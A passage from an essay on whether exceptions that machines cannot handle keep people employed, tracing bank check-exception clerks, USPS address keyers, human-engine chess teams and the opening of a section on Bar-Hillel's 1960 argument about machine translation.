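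The productivity figures fit the argument less well. Output per worker rose by 38 percent upstairs, where people made the decisions, and by about 27 percent downstairs, where software had started reading checks. The number of exceptions had not changed, but each one took less time, because much of that time had gone on finding the check and passing it around, and very little on judgment. Assuming a 400-minute working day, an exception took four minutes before the change and just under three after it. People who defend work on exceptions usually have in mind the difficult part of each case, but an employer pays for the time spent on the whole case, which can fall even if the difficult part gets no easier.

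The jobs did get better. Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $10.64 in 1993 to $13.50 in 1998, and most clerks moved up a pay grade. Part of the pay increase may come from counting better-paid clerks only in the later figure. The $10.64 was the average for the lower job class, which held 80 percent of the clerks, while the journal version of the study gives $13.50 as the average for the whole unit, where the higher class had grown from 20 to 35 percent.

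The bank also changed whom it hired. Managers found that they could teach computer skills but had trouble teaching clerks to "see the whole picture" of how one exception leads to another. They started asking applicants how they had solved problems in earlier jobs, and the department recruited college graduates for the first time. Almost all of the 180 jobs that disappeared had belonged to people with only a high school education. Because turnover was high, the bank did not have to lay anyone off, but later applicants with the same schooling would have found fewer openings and more competition for them.

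Handling exceptions made for better jobs at Cabot because a vice president wanted it to. Some other banks installed the same cameras but kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs. Autor and colleagues guessed that competition would favor Cabot's approach in the long run, but thought it too early to tell.

### What came after 2002

Autor and colleagues expected better software to replace more keyers on the ground floor. They noted that keyers working from images could be anywhere, and that competition might push the work to countries with lower wages. One bank, SunTrust, was already sending images from many of its sites to a fast team near Atlanta. They also thought a change in the law could eliminate the jobs of the ground-floor workers who packed checks for delivery. Federal Reserve rules required banks to return the paper check to the bank that had to pay it, and many states let customers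 demand their old checks back, as two-thirds of Cabot's customers did.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government grounded aircraft, and checks that normally crossed the country by plane stopped moving. As the San Francisco Fed explained in *Is the Fed still in the business of processing checks?* (2012), this helped bring about the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, or Check 21, which took effect in October 2004. The act gave an image of a check the same legal standing as the original, so customers could keep writing paper checks but banks no longer had to send them by plane.

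The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also sells check processing to other banks. According to the Federal Reserve (2010), every item it processed was on paper when the law took effect, and almost 99 percent were images by early 2010. It processed paper checks at 45 offices in late 2003 and only in Cleveland after February 2010. Bank Systems & Technology reported in *Federal Reserve Cuts Another Check Processing Center* that the work employed about 4,000 people in the middle of the decade. By 2007 it employed about 15 percent of the Fed's 21,000 staff, or a little over 3,000 people, and most of the closures in the decade's second half were still to come.

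The prediction about packers was therefore right. The economists were also right to think that machines were unlikely to take over removing staples any time soon. Instead, customers now deposit many checks as images, so the paper never reaches the bank, and whoever takes the picture removes any staple first.

Nobody at Cabot seems to have expected people to write fewer checks. Autor and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve projection that the number of checks would grow by 1 percent a year for the next 15 years, but it was already falling. In *Request for Information and Comment*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, Foley, Spear and colleagues (2025) date the peak to 1992. Americans wrote about 50 billion checks in 1995, 42 billion in 2001, 37 billion in 2003 and 11 billion in 2021. Debit cards and automatic bank transfers took their place. The decline would have been hard to see from inside Cabot,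 because the bank kept buying other banks and its own check volume kept rising.

The decline in check volume matters more for the exceptions department than any change in the software. Assuming that 3 percent of checks remained exceptions and clerks kept working at their 1996 pace, the department would have grown from 470 clerks to about 545 in 15 years if volume had grown as projected. The exceptions argument would have looked sound the whole time. If Cabot's volume had instead followed the national total from 2001 to 2021, the department would have needed about 120 clerks. Reorganization and imaging together had removed 28 percent of the jobs. The decline of the check would have removed nearly three-quarters of the rest, even if exceptions were as hard to handle as before. Better software would have had to cut the exception rate from 3 percent to about 0.8 percent to have the same effect.

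These projections come from one bank, and its record stops in the late 1990s. The last change Autor and colleagues report in the department's size is renewed growth after another acquisition.

### Whether to keep the service at all

On December 4, 2025, the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on the future of its check services (Federal Reserve Board, 2025). It said that check use had fallen steadily, fraud had risen and the equipment would soon need substantial investment. The options included paying for new equipment, letting the service become less reliable, cutting it back or largely winding it down. The law requires the Fed to recover its costs through fees over the long run, so fewer checks mean a higher fee for each.

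Federal Reserve Governor Bowman (2025), in *Statement on the Request for Information and Comment*, objected that the request seemed to favor ending the Fed's check services while checks were still important. Checks made up only about 5 percent of noncash payments in 2021, but 21 percent of their value. Two groups that represent large banks, The Clearing House and the Bank Policy Institute, urged the Fed in their *Joint response to Federal Reserve RFI* (2026) to consider setting a target date for ending the services, and to keep them reliable until then. They acknowledged that many customers would be slow to stop using checks. Older and rural people often prefer them, some churches accept nothing else, and businesses like payments that identify the invoice they cover.

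The Federal Reserve received more than 330 comments, many defending the check. It decided to keep providing its core check services for now, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Reserve's Check-Processing Costs Surge as Recovery Rate Falls Below 80 Percent* (2026). On November 12, 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) announced changes to "streamline and adjust" them. Bureaucracy Times reports that the Fed expects to recover only 78.9 percent of the service's cost in 2027, compared with 99.6 percent in 2025, despite raising prices. PYMNTS, in *Fed Raises Check Fees as Businesses Keep Writing Them* (2026), puts the average increase at 5.4 percent and found in a survey that 59 percent of businesses still use checks. Americans wrote about 9 billion checks in 2024.

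Other governments have moved faster to end checks. AlterNet's *Expert fears Trump will try to abolish paper checks* (2026) reports that Germany will end them at the end of 2027 and Australia by 2030. A US executive order has directed federal agencies to stop writing them.

Low volume protected the telephone operators on Santa Catalina, but shrinking volume threatens the whole check processing service, including whatever exceptions it still produces. The machines are already in place and cost nearly as much to run for 9 billion checks as for 40 billion.

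### Fraud

One objection is that checks are now more trouble than they used to be. The Clearing House and Bank Policy Institute describe a spread of mail theft and check fraud since the COVID-19 pandemic, and say that exception processing is costly. Imaging causes part of the problem. Watermarks and holograms are of little use when a bank sees only a picture of the check. A check that the customer keeps after photographing it can also be deposited again, and the Fed sells a service that warns banks of duplicates.

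Fraud has very likely increased the share of checks that need a person, and perhaps the time each one takes, but it is much less likely to have brought the jobs back. Check volume fell from 42 billion to 11 billion, so the exception rate would have had to rise from 3 percent to more than 11 percent to keep the number of exceptions level. Software also handles some of the extra work. Many businesses send their bank a list of the checks they have issued, and the bank's system compares each check with the list, so a person sees only the mismatches.

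As exceptions became harder and more expensive to handle, the banks' representatives asked for a date on which checks would end, rather than for more clerks. That request is better evidence about the future of this work than the fraud figures are. An employer can train people to handle expensive exceptions, as Cabot did, but it can also drop the product that produces them, and it has more reason to do so when the cases are harder.

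### The claims at Cabot and after

A bank that accepts checks still needs somebody to deal with forged ones, so the argument holds if it means only that some people will be needed. Its stronger form, that many will be needed, also held for a surprisingly long time. In the mid-1990s, two generations after the introduction of magnetic ink, most of the people who processed checks at Cabot worked on exceptions. But that depended on customers continuing to write checks, which had nothing to do with what machines could do. The better jobs did appear, but they went to fewer people, many of them with more schooling than the clerks they replaced.

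Card payments and bank transfers go wrong too, and people handle many of the disputes, so supporters of the exceptions argument could reply that the exceptions have only moved. But the new payments don't reproduce all the old exceptions. Most of Cabot's exceptions clerks worked on overdrafts, which arise because a shop accepts a check days before the bank finds out whether the account can cover it. With a debit card, the shop's terminal contacts the bank before the sale goes through, and the bank's computer can refuse the payment if there isn't enough money.

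## Unreadable addresses in the mail

The US Postal Service's machines have to read whatever addresses other people put on envelopes, whereas a bank can print the account numbers on its customers' checks in magnetic ink. Since the early 1990s, people called keyers have typed in the addresses that the machines cannot read. They work in offices called remote encoding centers, where they see the mail only as images on a screen. The Postal Service would hardly need keyers if the machines could read everything, so the number of keyers is an unusually direct measure of how many people exceptions can employ.

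### From envelope to barcode

At a processing plant, a machine photographs each letter and software tries to read the address. If it succeeds, the plant prints a barcode on the envelope, which later machines use to sort the letter. If it fails, a second program tries. GAO's *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes this program as the same basic technology with more time to work on each address. If that fails too, the image goes to a remote encoding center, where a keyer types enough of the address to produce a barcode, using shortcuts that save keystrokes.

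According to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, a keyer must be able to finish a poorly written address every 4.1 seconds. Much of the difficulty comes from handwriting, where an N can look like an R. Other addresses are legible but out of order, because the sender lives abroad and doesn't know the American format, or because a printer has pushed half the street number onto the wrong line.

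Those few seconds save other people's time, since a letter without a barcode takes more work to sort at every later stage. The centers were therefore part of the automation, and the Postal Service opened them to save labor.

### The plan to phase the work out

The Postal Service at first expected better software to phase out the keying of unreadable addresses, contrary to the exceptions argument. Partly for that reason, it decided in July 1991 to hire contractors for the work. After the postal unions objected, it agreed in November 1993 to use its own employees instead, with up to 70 percent of the hours going to "transitional" employees, who had lower pay and limited benefits. The first center under this agreement opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and the Postal Service expected it to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016).

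By September 1995 the plan had grown to as many as 75 centers keying 23 billion images a year, with no date for ending the work. The American Postal Workers Union, which represented the keyers, said the program was now a permanent part of mail processing. GAO estimated the program would need at least 17,000 operators. Three months later, GAO's *Postal Employment and Barcoding* (1995) found that transitional employees at the centers accounted for the largest increase in the Postal Service's noncareer staff. Automation was creating jobs at that point, and nearly everyone involved expected it to create more.

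The Postal Service opened 55 centers, where workers keyed in addresses from 19 billion images in 1997. *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter* (Govindaraju, 2016) reports that the centers employed 32,000 people that year. Closures began in 1999, and by 2014 only the Salt Lake City center was left.

### Estimating the number of keyers

The staffing formula is easy to apply here because the Postal Service counts its exceptions. Multiplying daily mail volume by the exception rate gives the number of images to process each day. Each keyer processed roughly 6,500 images a day, The Salt Lake Tribune reported, so dividing by 6,500 gives the number of keyers at work. Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* reports that about 75,000 of the 3 million pieces that pass through one Utah plant each day need another look. That is an exception rate of 2.5 percent, and it would occupy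 about 12 keyers.

The table applies the same calculation to the whole country. The centers run every day of the year, while a full-time employee works perhaps 240 days, so the centers need about one and a half times as many employees as are at work on any one day. Both columns of keyers are estimates that assume the rate was 6,500 in all three years.

| Year | Images per day | Keyers at work each day (estimate) | Keyers on the payroll (estimate) | Staff reported |
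|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 million | 8,000 | 12,200 | 32,000 |
| 2015 | 5.5 million | 840 | 1,280 | more than 1,600 |
| 2024 | 2.3 million | 350 | 540 | more than 730 |

For 2015 and 2024, the estimate is between 70 and 80 percent of the reported staff. This is roughly as expected because the staff includes supervisors and part-time workers.

The estimate for 1997 is less than half the reported figure. Keyers were slower then, processing around 740 images an hour in GAO's data, compared with 879 in 2022, but correcting for this raises the estimate only to about 14,500. Part-time work probably explains most of the remaining gap. When the Postal Service announced that it was closing its center in Glendale, Arizona, 500 of the 727 employees there were part-time and temporary, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009).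 The early centers also lost time because each terminal handled one city's mail, so keyers had to change seats when another city fell behind. Any keyer can now process images from anywhere in the country.

Keyers sped up even though the images got harder. Barbara Batin, the manager in Salt Lake City, said her staff used to get fairly legible letters that the machines couldn't yet read, but now got "the worst of the worst" (Hot Air, *Where mail with illegible addresses goes to be read*, 2013). The exceptions argument relies on the assumption that the cases left over take longer. Here, as in Cabot Bank's exceptions department, better organization probably saved more time than the harder cases added.

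Employment fell by more than 95 percent between 1997 and 2024 by either count. The claim that exceptions would need many people was true for about a decade.

### Better reading and fewer letters

*Handwriting hackers*, an article in the Postal Service's employee newsletter, USPS Link, attributes the decline to both better technology and fewer handwritten addresses. Better technology would mean the exceptions argument was wrong about what machines could do, while fewer handwritten addresses would mean it failed for the same reason as at Cabot, where customers stopped writing checks.

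The Postal Service's equipment could read 2 percent of handwritten addresses when it set up the centers, 95 percent by 2009 and nearly 98 percent by 2013. USPS Link's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* puts the share for all addresses, handwritten and printed, at under half in the 1990s and about 99 percent in 2024.

Much of the early progress came from a group at the University at Buffalo that included Venu Govindaraju. The group used a *lexicon-driven* method, in which a program compares a handwritten word with a list of possible words and picks the best match. This suits addresses, because the ZIP code narrows the possible street names. In January 1997, when the method was new, a Postal Service manager said it would "do the seemingly impossible". Six years later, Autor, Levy and Murnane were still using the scrawl on a check as an everyday example of writing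 that people could read and programs could not.

First-Class Mail volume also fell over the same years, from 99.7 billion pieces in 1997 to 62.6 billion in 2015, according to USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926*. If the share needing a keyer had stayed the same, the centers would have received about 11.9 billion images in 2015, down from 19 billion in 1997. They received 2 billion, so by this estimate the drop in mail cut the work by a factor of 1.6 and better machine reading cut it by a further factor of 6.

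First-Class Mail is a poor measure of hand-addressed mail, however, because it includes bills and bank statements with printed addresses. Personal letters declined faster. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General, correspondence mail has declined mainly because people send less personal correspondence. Conversable Economist's *Decline in US Mail Leveling Out* (2017) found that single-piece First-Class Mail, which excludes the presorted mailings of large senders, had fallen by 70 percent per adult since 1996. If hand-addressed letters fell that much, the number of images would have dropped to 5.7 billion even without better machines, and better reading would account only for the remaining factor of about 3.

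Better reading was therefore probably the larger cause up to 2015, but not by as much as the reading rates suggest. The causes after that are less clear. *The tech that the US Post Office gave us*, an article from 2025, gives the same rates the Postal Service reported in 2013, nearly 98 percent for handwritten addresses and 99.5 percent for printed ones. Either the software has hardly improved on letters since then or nobody has updated the figures. First-Class Mail fell another 29 percent between 2015 and 2024, while the number of images fell 58 percent, so something besides the decline in letters was reducing the work.

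### Parcels, forwarded mail and customs forms

New kinds of exception replaced the old ones to some extent, as supporters of the exceptions argument would expect. In 2016 the machines read about 99 percent of letters but only 80 percent of packages, so a package was about 20 times as likely as a letter to need a keyer. Americans were also ordering more online. The Salt Lake City center took over work from the centers that closed, including change-of-address mail and addresses in unfamiliar places. By 2022 it was processing customs declarations, helping to detect unpaid postage, and tagging images for artificial intelligence.

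For a while the new work nearly made up for the loss of the old. The center handled about 5.5 million images a day in 2015 and 4.7 million in 2021, a decline of 14 percent, while First-Class Mail fell by 19 percent. The surge in parcels during the pandemic may have helped. The daily average then fell to 3 million in 2022 and 2.3 million in 2024.

The Postal Service still delivered 22.7 million packages a day in 2025, according to USPS's *Postal Facts*. If one in five had still needed a keyer, packages alone would have produced 4.5 million images a day, about twice what the center received for every kind of mail in 2024. Either the machines must have become much better at reading packages, or shippers must have sent more of them with labels that need no reading. Packages, like handwritten letters, started with a high exception rate, but the rate for packages fell faster than their number grew.

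Visitors to the center during these years heard, correctly, that it was hiring, but a workplace where people often leave can hire every year and still shrink. In 2016 Batin was recruiting, and Holli Apodaca, who had started in 1997 and hoped to last 20 years, told the Tribune there was "not a doubt in my mind" that she would. She was still there, as a supervisor, when USPS Link's *Key player* profiled her, but the staff had dropped from more than 1,600 to about 1,070. In 2022 The Postal Record advised readers not to write the center off, since it was hiring 100 more keyers on top of its 870. Two years later the center had just over 730 employees.

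### What kind of job it was

Keying remained a plain clerical job. In 1995 transitional employees earned $9.74 an hour and career employees started at $11.44. Adjusted for inflation, these wages were roughly what Cabot's exceptions clerks earned before the bank reorganized their work. Unlike the bank, the Postal Service kept the task narrow. Keyers must type at least 32 words a minute, take speed and accuracy tests twice a week, and work in silence, though after a probationary period they may listen to audiobooks or music. During the 2015 holiday season, many worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month.

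The Postal Record calls the work monotonous but adds that many people stay for decades, often because they like not having to deal with customers. Apodaca left a customer service job at a computer company to do this work. Their preference deserves some weight, but the argument's prediction that harder cases would bring more skill and higher pay did not come true here. The cases got harder, and the employer responded mainly by measuring speed.

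When the Glendale center closed, its 227 career employees had a right to other postal jobs under their union agreement, while its 500 temporary employees got counseling on how to find work elsewhere. Post & Parcel's *USPS announce job cuts* puts the total at about 1,490 jobs for Glendale and the two other centers that closed at about the same time. The Postal Service had hired temporary staff because it expected the work to end, so most of the people who handled the exceptions had the least protection when the centers closed.

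### Why one center is left

The prediction that the center would last ten years was also wrong. In April 2026, 32 years after the center opened, USPS's *RIF Competitive Areas for the Postal Service* (2026) still listed it as a separate unit. This is strong evidence that some work on exceptions can outlast an employer's plans to eliminate it.

Money explains this at least as well as any limit on software. GAO found that keying 1,000 images cost about $28 in the Postal Service's own centers. At that price, the 19 billion images of 1997 cost about $535 million, and software that eliminated half of them would have saved more than $250 million a year. Improvements were therefore worth paying for, such as the upgrade of the second reading program at 350 plants, for which Lockheed Martin (2005) received a contract worth up to $120 million. The 840 million images of 2024 would have cost about $24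 million at the 1995 price, or some $70 million if the cost per image has tripled since. As exceptions become rarer, eliminating them saves less, which leaves the last keyers in much the same position as the telephone operators on Santa Catalina.

That protection weakens when better software becomes cheap. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Postal Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists address recognition among more than 35 uses of AI that the Postal Service has approved or is testing. In the accompanying podcast, *Postal Applications of A.I.*, one of the paper's researchers says that the Postal Service already uses computer vision to correct addresses in real time, which is close to what keyers do. According to FedScoop's *USPS exploring AI in hiring, but reassures humans won't soon be replaced*, the paper also predicts that AI will not soon replace human workers. But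 that forecast covers the whole Postal Service, including letter carriers, so it is weak evidence about the 730 people who read pictures of addresses.

The Postal Service could also have stopped accepting addresses that are hard to read. Batin says that Canada Post sent representatives to study the method but decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. She doubts that the Postal Service would do the same, because its customers value a handwritten letter from a grandmother more than a typed one. If she is right, the keyers have some of their work because the Postal Service chose to accommodate its customers' handwriting.

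Keyers can't resolve some addresses either. One envelope was addressed to "the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore", with a ZIP code. The keyer couldn't get a street number from that, however good they were at reading handwriting, so they sent the envelope to the local post office, hoping somebody there would know the house.

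## Chess played by people with computers

The keyers in Salt Lake City know which addresses need a person because the machines have already failed to read them. A chess program, or engine, produces a move in every position without indicating which ones need a person, so anyone working with it has to notice when a move is bad. For some years a few people did this so well that chess became the best-known evidence that a person with a machine beats a machine alone.

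In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match of what he called advanced chess against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before. Kasparov thought the computers had canceled his advantage in calculating tactics.

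In 2005 PlayChess, a server run by the German company ChessBase, hosted the first of a series of "freestyle" tournaments, in which entrants could use any help they liked. Players call a team of a person and a program a *centaur*. According to Kasparov, even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several programs on three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters.

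Kasparov drew a rule from this in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He added that it was also superior to a strong player with a machine but a worse process. In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen treated freestyle chess as a preview of a labor market that would pay well for skill in working with intelligent machines, even when the machine knew more about the subject than the person did. Both versions rely on the exceptions argument, since the person is useful for handling the positions the engine gets wrong.

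### What the person added

Much of the human player's work came before the game. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, described studying an opponent's old games to find a favorite opening that nobody had properly tested, then preparing a line against it. During the game he listed possible moves by type of piece, made the engine examine moves it had skipped, and sometimes rejected the move it rated highest. He was still using a computer he had owned since 2008.

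People also contributed by choosing between engines. A player in a 2017 freestyle tournament wrote in TalkChess' *$20,000 ICUC* that the Stockfish engine still had some weaknesses in judging positions. At critical points, the player compared its evaluation with those of other engines and picked an aggressive move from their suggestions, on a hunch that it would lead to an attack.

The person could also see beyond the engine's *horizon*, the limit of how far ahead it searches. The standard example is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has a barrier the stronger side can never break. An engine with an extra pawn may rate such a position as winning, while a person can see that it is a draw. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the 32nd world correspondence champion, Jon Edwards, gives a similar case. The engines of the time favored castling in one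 position because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could then block the dark squares and draw, so he moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win.

In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Edwards played a new twelfth move that at first seemed to lose a piece. Its point became clear only four moves later, with a bishop sacrifice. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". He chose both examples himself, so they show that such insights existed but are weak evidence of how common they were.

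### Freestyle results from 2005 to 2017

Kasparov's rule rested mainly on one tournament. In University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. He judged them all with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine released in August 2013. He measured how often each entrant chose the same move as Stockfish, and the entrant's average error, meaning how much worse its moves were than the best ones by Stockfish's evaluation.

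Freestyle teams produced 8 of the 10 best performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100, but their average error was slightly higher than the programs'. That is a weaker result than Kasparov's rule suggests, and average error may be the more important measure, because one serious mistake can lose a game after ten excellent moves. However, the programs had more time in the test matches where their errors were lowest. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 or 30 seconds a move. The freestyle teams were probably somewhat better than the programs in those years, though by less than the story of the two amateurs implies.

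By 2017 there was hardly any difference between engines playing alone and centaurs, the teams of people and engines. The InfinityChess server held a freestyle tournament that year with $20,000 in prizes, and an entrant called Ozymandias kept a running analysis in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* on TalkChess. After 20 games, Zor and another entry listed as engine-only each had 11.5 points, and the best centaurs had 11. Ozymandias had corrected these scores for mouse slips and lost connections. The lead is weak evidence that engines were stronger, because luck can easily move a 20-game score by a point, even though 85 percent of Zor's games were draws. Ozymandias had also noted earlier that Zor was lucky to face two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first one's losing line.

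The entries marked as centaurs in the table scored a total of 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49 percent. This is not a clean comparison, because some of the weakest entrants were centaurs and Ozymandias found several games with the wrong label. Still, adding a person no longer gave a general advantage. Ozymandias believed that a centaur played slightly better than an engine, but called the choice "more a question of style than one of strength."

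Thomas Zipproth, who developed an opening library for engines, explained the change in terms close to the exceptions argument. He had noticed about a year and a half earlier that more calculation could solve almost any difficult position, except for very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames, which came up too rarely to matter much.

Some people missed how fast this was happening. In 2018 Nastasio called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet and thought that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself the game, would struggle to win even once against it. Morrow doubted that such engines could catch up with what correspondence players had learned, but also saw that players could increasingly prepare safe openings and never lose, and said that centaur chess "won't last much longer". Five years later, Edwards blamed neural-network engines for making wins so hard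 to find.

### The last wins in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess should favor the human player more than any other form of the game. Players in the world championship have 50 days for every 10 moves, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Yet the champions have won fewer and fewer games. The table combines Edwards's account with the results in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

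| Final | Began | Games the champion won |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965 | 12 |
| 24th | 2009 | 6 |
| 27th | 2011 | 3 |
| 29th | 2015 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | none, except by an opponent's death |

One of Edwards's two wins in the 32nd final came from a clerical error. In another game he had a four-step plan to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward and then attack on the other side of the board. One step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he tried something else and drew anyway. He now thinks this kind of slow maneuvering may be human players' main remaining hope.

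The only wins in the 33rd ICCF World Championship final were awarded because a player died. In a forum thread, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, noted 55 draws by late November 2023, and another member guessed that the only win might come from someone copying an engine's move wrongly. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died on December 7, and his opponents received wins in their unfinished games against him. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the other 126 games were all draws. The ten players who gained a win from Dronov's death shared the title, and the six who had already drawn with him did not.

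The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players. By August 2026 they had finished 54 percent of their games, "unfortunately all in draws!", according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

### Whether the draws prove anything

These results don't quite prove that the person adds nothing. Most strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If they are right, two very good sides will draw even when one is better than the other. And because each side in a correspondence game is a person using engines, the people's contributions may cancel out.

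Engine contests have the same problem, and their organizers get around it by choosing the openings. In the final that ChessBase's *Thoresen Chess Engines Competition* (2017) describes, two programs play each chosen opening twice, once with each color. Players in the Lichess forum discussion *ELO rating* explain that the organizers pick openings in which one side is ahead by about a pawn, so that a win and a draw are roughly equally likely. The better program then sometimes wins with the stronger side and draws with the weaker one. This reveals differences in strength between engines that would draw almost every game from the normal starting position. It could also reveal differences between centaurs and engines, and a long match between them from such openings would be a much better test than the world finals.

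Correspondence players have started to use openings like these. A participant in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* mentions an experimental tournament at a high rating level. The tournament should produce more wins, but both sides again include a person.

Lost games are better evidence than draws about the person's role. One Lichess commenter counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 candidates' tournament, the stage before the final, and said the decisive mistake was a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. Another commenter defended the human contribution, especially in the opening, and cited a loss in a current qualifying event as a sign that engines could still improve. The first commenter replied that even a very weak engine would have rejected the losing move immediately, so a person must have overruled the engine.

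A person who improves a weak engine's play can make a stronger engine's play worse. In an invented example, an engine chooses a bad move in 100 of every 1,000 positions. Its human partner corrects 80 of these and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the 900 good moves, which is 18, so the partner helps. Now suppose that a better engine chooses a bad move in only 10 positions. With the same judgment, the partner corrects 8 of these but wrongly rejects about 20 good moves. As an engine's errors become rarer, a growing share of its partner's objections will be mistaken unless the partner improves too. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where the operator had to check a computer that the plant had installed because it made better decisions.

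The draws therefore support a narrower conclusion, that a person can hardly improve the result against an opponent with a good engine, because the best possible result is a draw and the engine can almost certainly get one alone. Reading an address has a similar limit, because a correct reading can't be improved. In work without such a limit, small human improvements could keep their value for longer.

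### Judging the claims

The claim that people are still needed is weaker for chess than for telephone switching or banking. Engines still misjudge some fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can hold a draw, but they can play whole games at the highest level without help. People choose the openings for engine contests, though they do so to keep games from ending in draws.

Chess offers almost no evidence about whether handling exceptions can employ many people, because playing chess with a computer's help was never an occupation of any size. Cowen drew an analogy from a tournament to the labor market, and later studies of people working with AI in other fields test it more directly. He saw the weakness in the analogy sooner than many of his readers did, writing on his blog later in 2013 that a turning point in freestyle chess might be approaching.

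Morrow and Edwards describe the work as absorbing research that rewarded patience, and people without a grandmaster's talent could excel at it. By the 33rd final, players were joking that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing each other. The claim that people would always be needed failed within about 12 years of the first freestyle tournament, or perhaps 15 in correspondence chess, where people had more time to think.

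### Playing for an audience

Professional chess has survived all this. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, according to Rahal's *100% accuracy for Ding Liren and Gukesh in their 4th game draw*, and the International Chess Federation's *Blend of generations* puts the fund for the 2026 Candidates at a record of at least €1 million. Sponsors could get the best possible moves from free software, but spectators evidently want to watch two people try to find them under pressure, with something to lose.

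Demand for grandmasters' games is a reason for human work that does not depend on exceptions. Engines can handle every position a grandmaster can, and their improvement does not reduce that demand. But this reason applies only where customers care who does the work. Bell's managers hoped that telephone subscribers would value an operator's personal attention, but most subscribers learned to dial. Postal customers may treasure a grandmother's handwriting, but few think about the keyer who reads it.

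Such demand may also provide a good living for only a few people. About 500,000 players hold an official rating for over-the-board games, according to FIDE (2026), and only a handful ever play for prizes of that size. Organizers also have to stop players from using engines. In its plan to let players earn a first rating online, FIDE stresses the integrity of the rating system, and Morrow said cheats were everywhere on sites that ban engines.

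Correspondence players, who have no comparable audience, have mostly tried to make draws matter less. *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015) proposed three-quarters of a point for a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes with a minor piece against a bare king. In a survey, 78.8 percent of the federation's respondents called the rising share of draws a major problem, according to ChessBase's *How many points should you get for a draw?* A tournament that began in November 2025 tested graded scores for draws, according to ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*. Banning engines has less support. The federation's rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but *Report of the Rules Director* (Doren, 2025) lists it among the ideas that failed to win a majority.

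The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, and it has postponed the 35th until 2027. Interest is growing at lower levels, where the preliminaries of the world championship drew 221 players in 2026, up from 180 the year before. *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026* (Frerichs, 2026) counts 841 new titles in 14 months, compared with 462 in the previous 12. Most of these players are amateurs who enjoy the research and don't have to show an employer that their work changes the result.

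## Translation

Many translators now do *post-editing*, in which a program drafts the whole translation and a person corrects it. The program does not mark the sentences it got wrong. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good machine translation would need post-editors, and few people have made the exceptions argument so precisely.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used the example "The box was in the pen," where Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel supposed that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A person translating into a language with a different word for each chooses the word for the playpen without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable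 program" would enable a computer to do the same.

Readers understand that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen because they know roughly how big things are. Dictionaries and grammars don't contain the fact that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they use what they already know. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that took *inkstand* as a sign of the writing tool would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

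Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do so.

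Bar-Hillel concluded that as long as such sentences sometimes occur, anyone who promises work comparable to a qualified translator's must employ a post-editor. He admitted that he had no idea how often they occur, and that a whole article might contain none. Still, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

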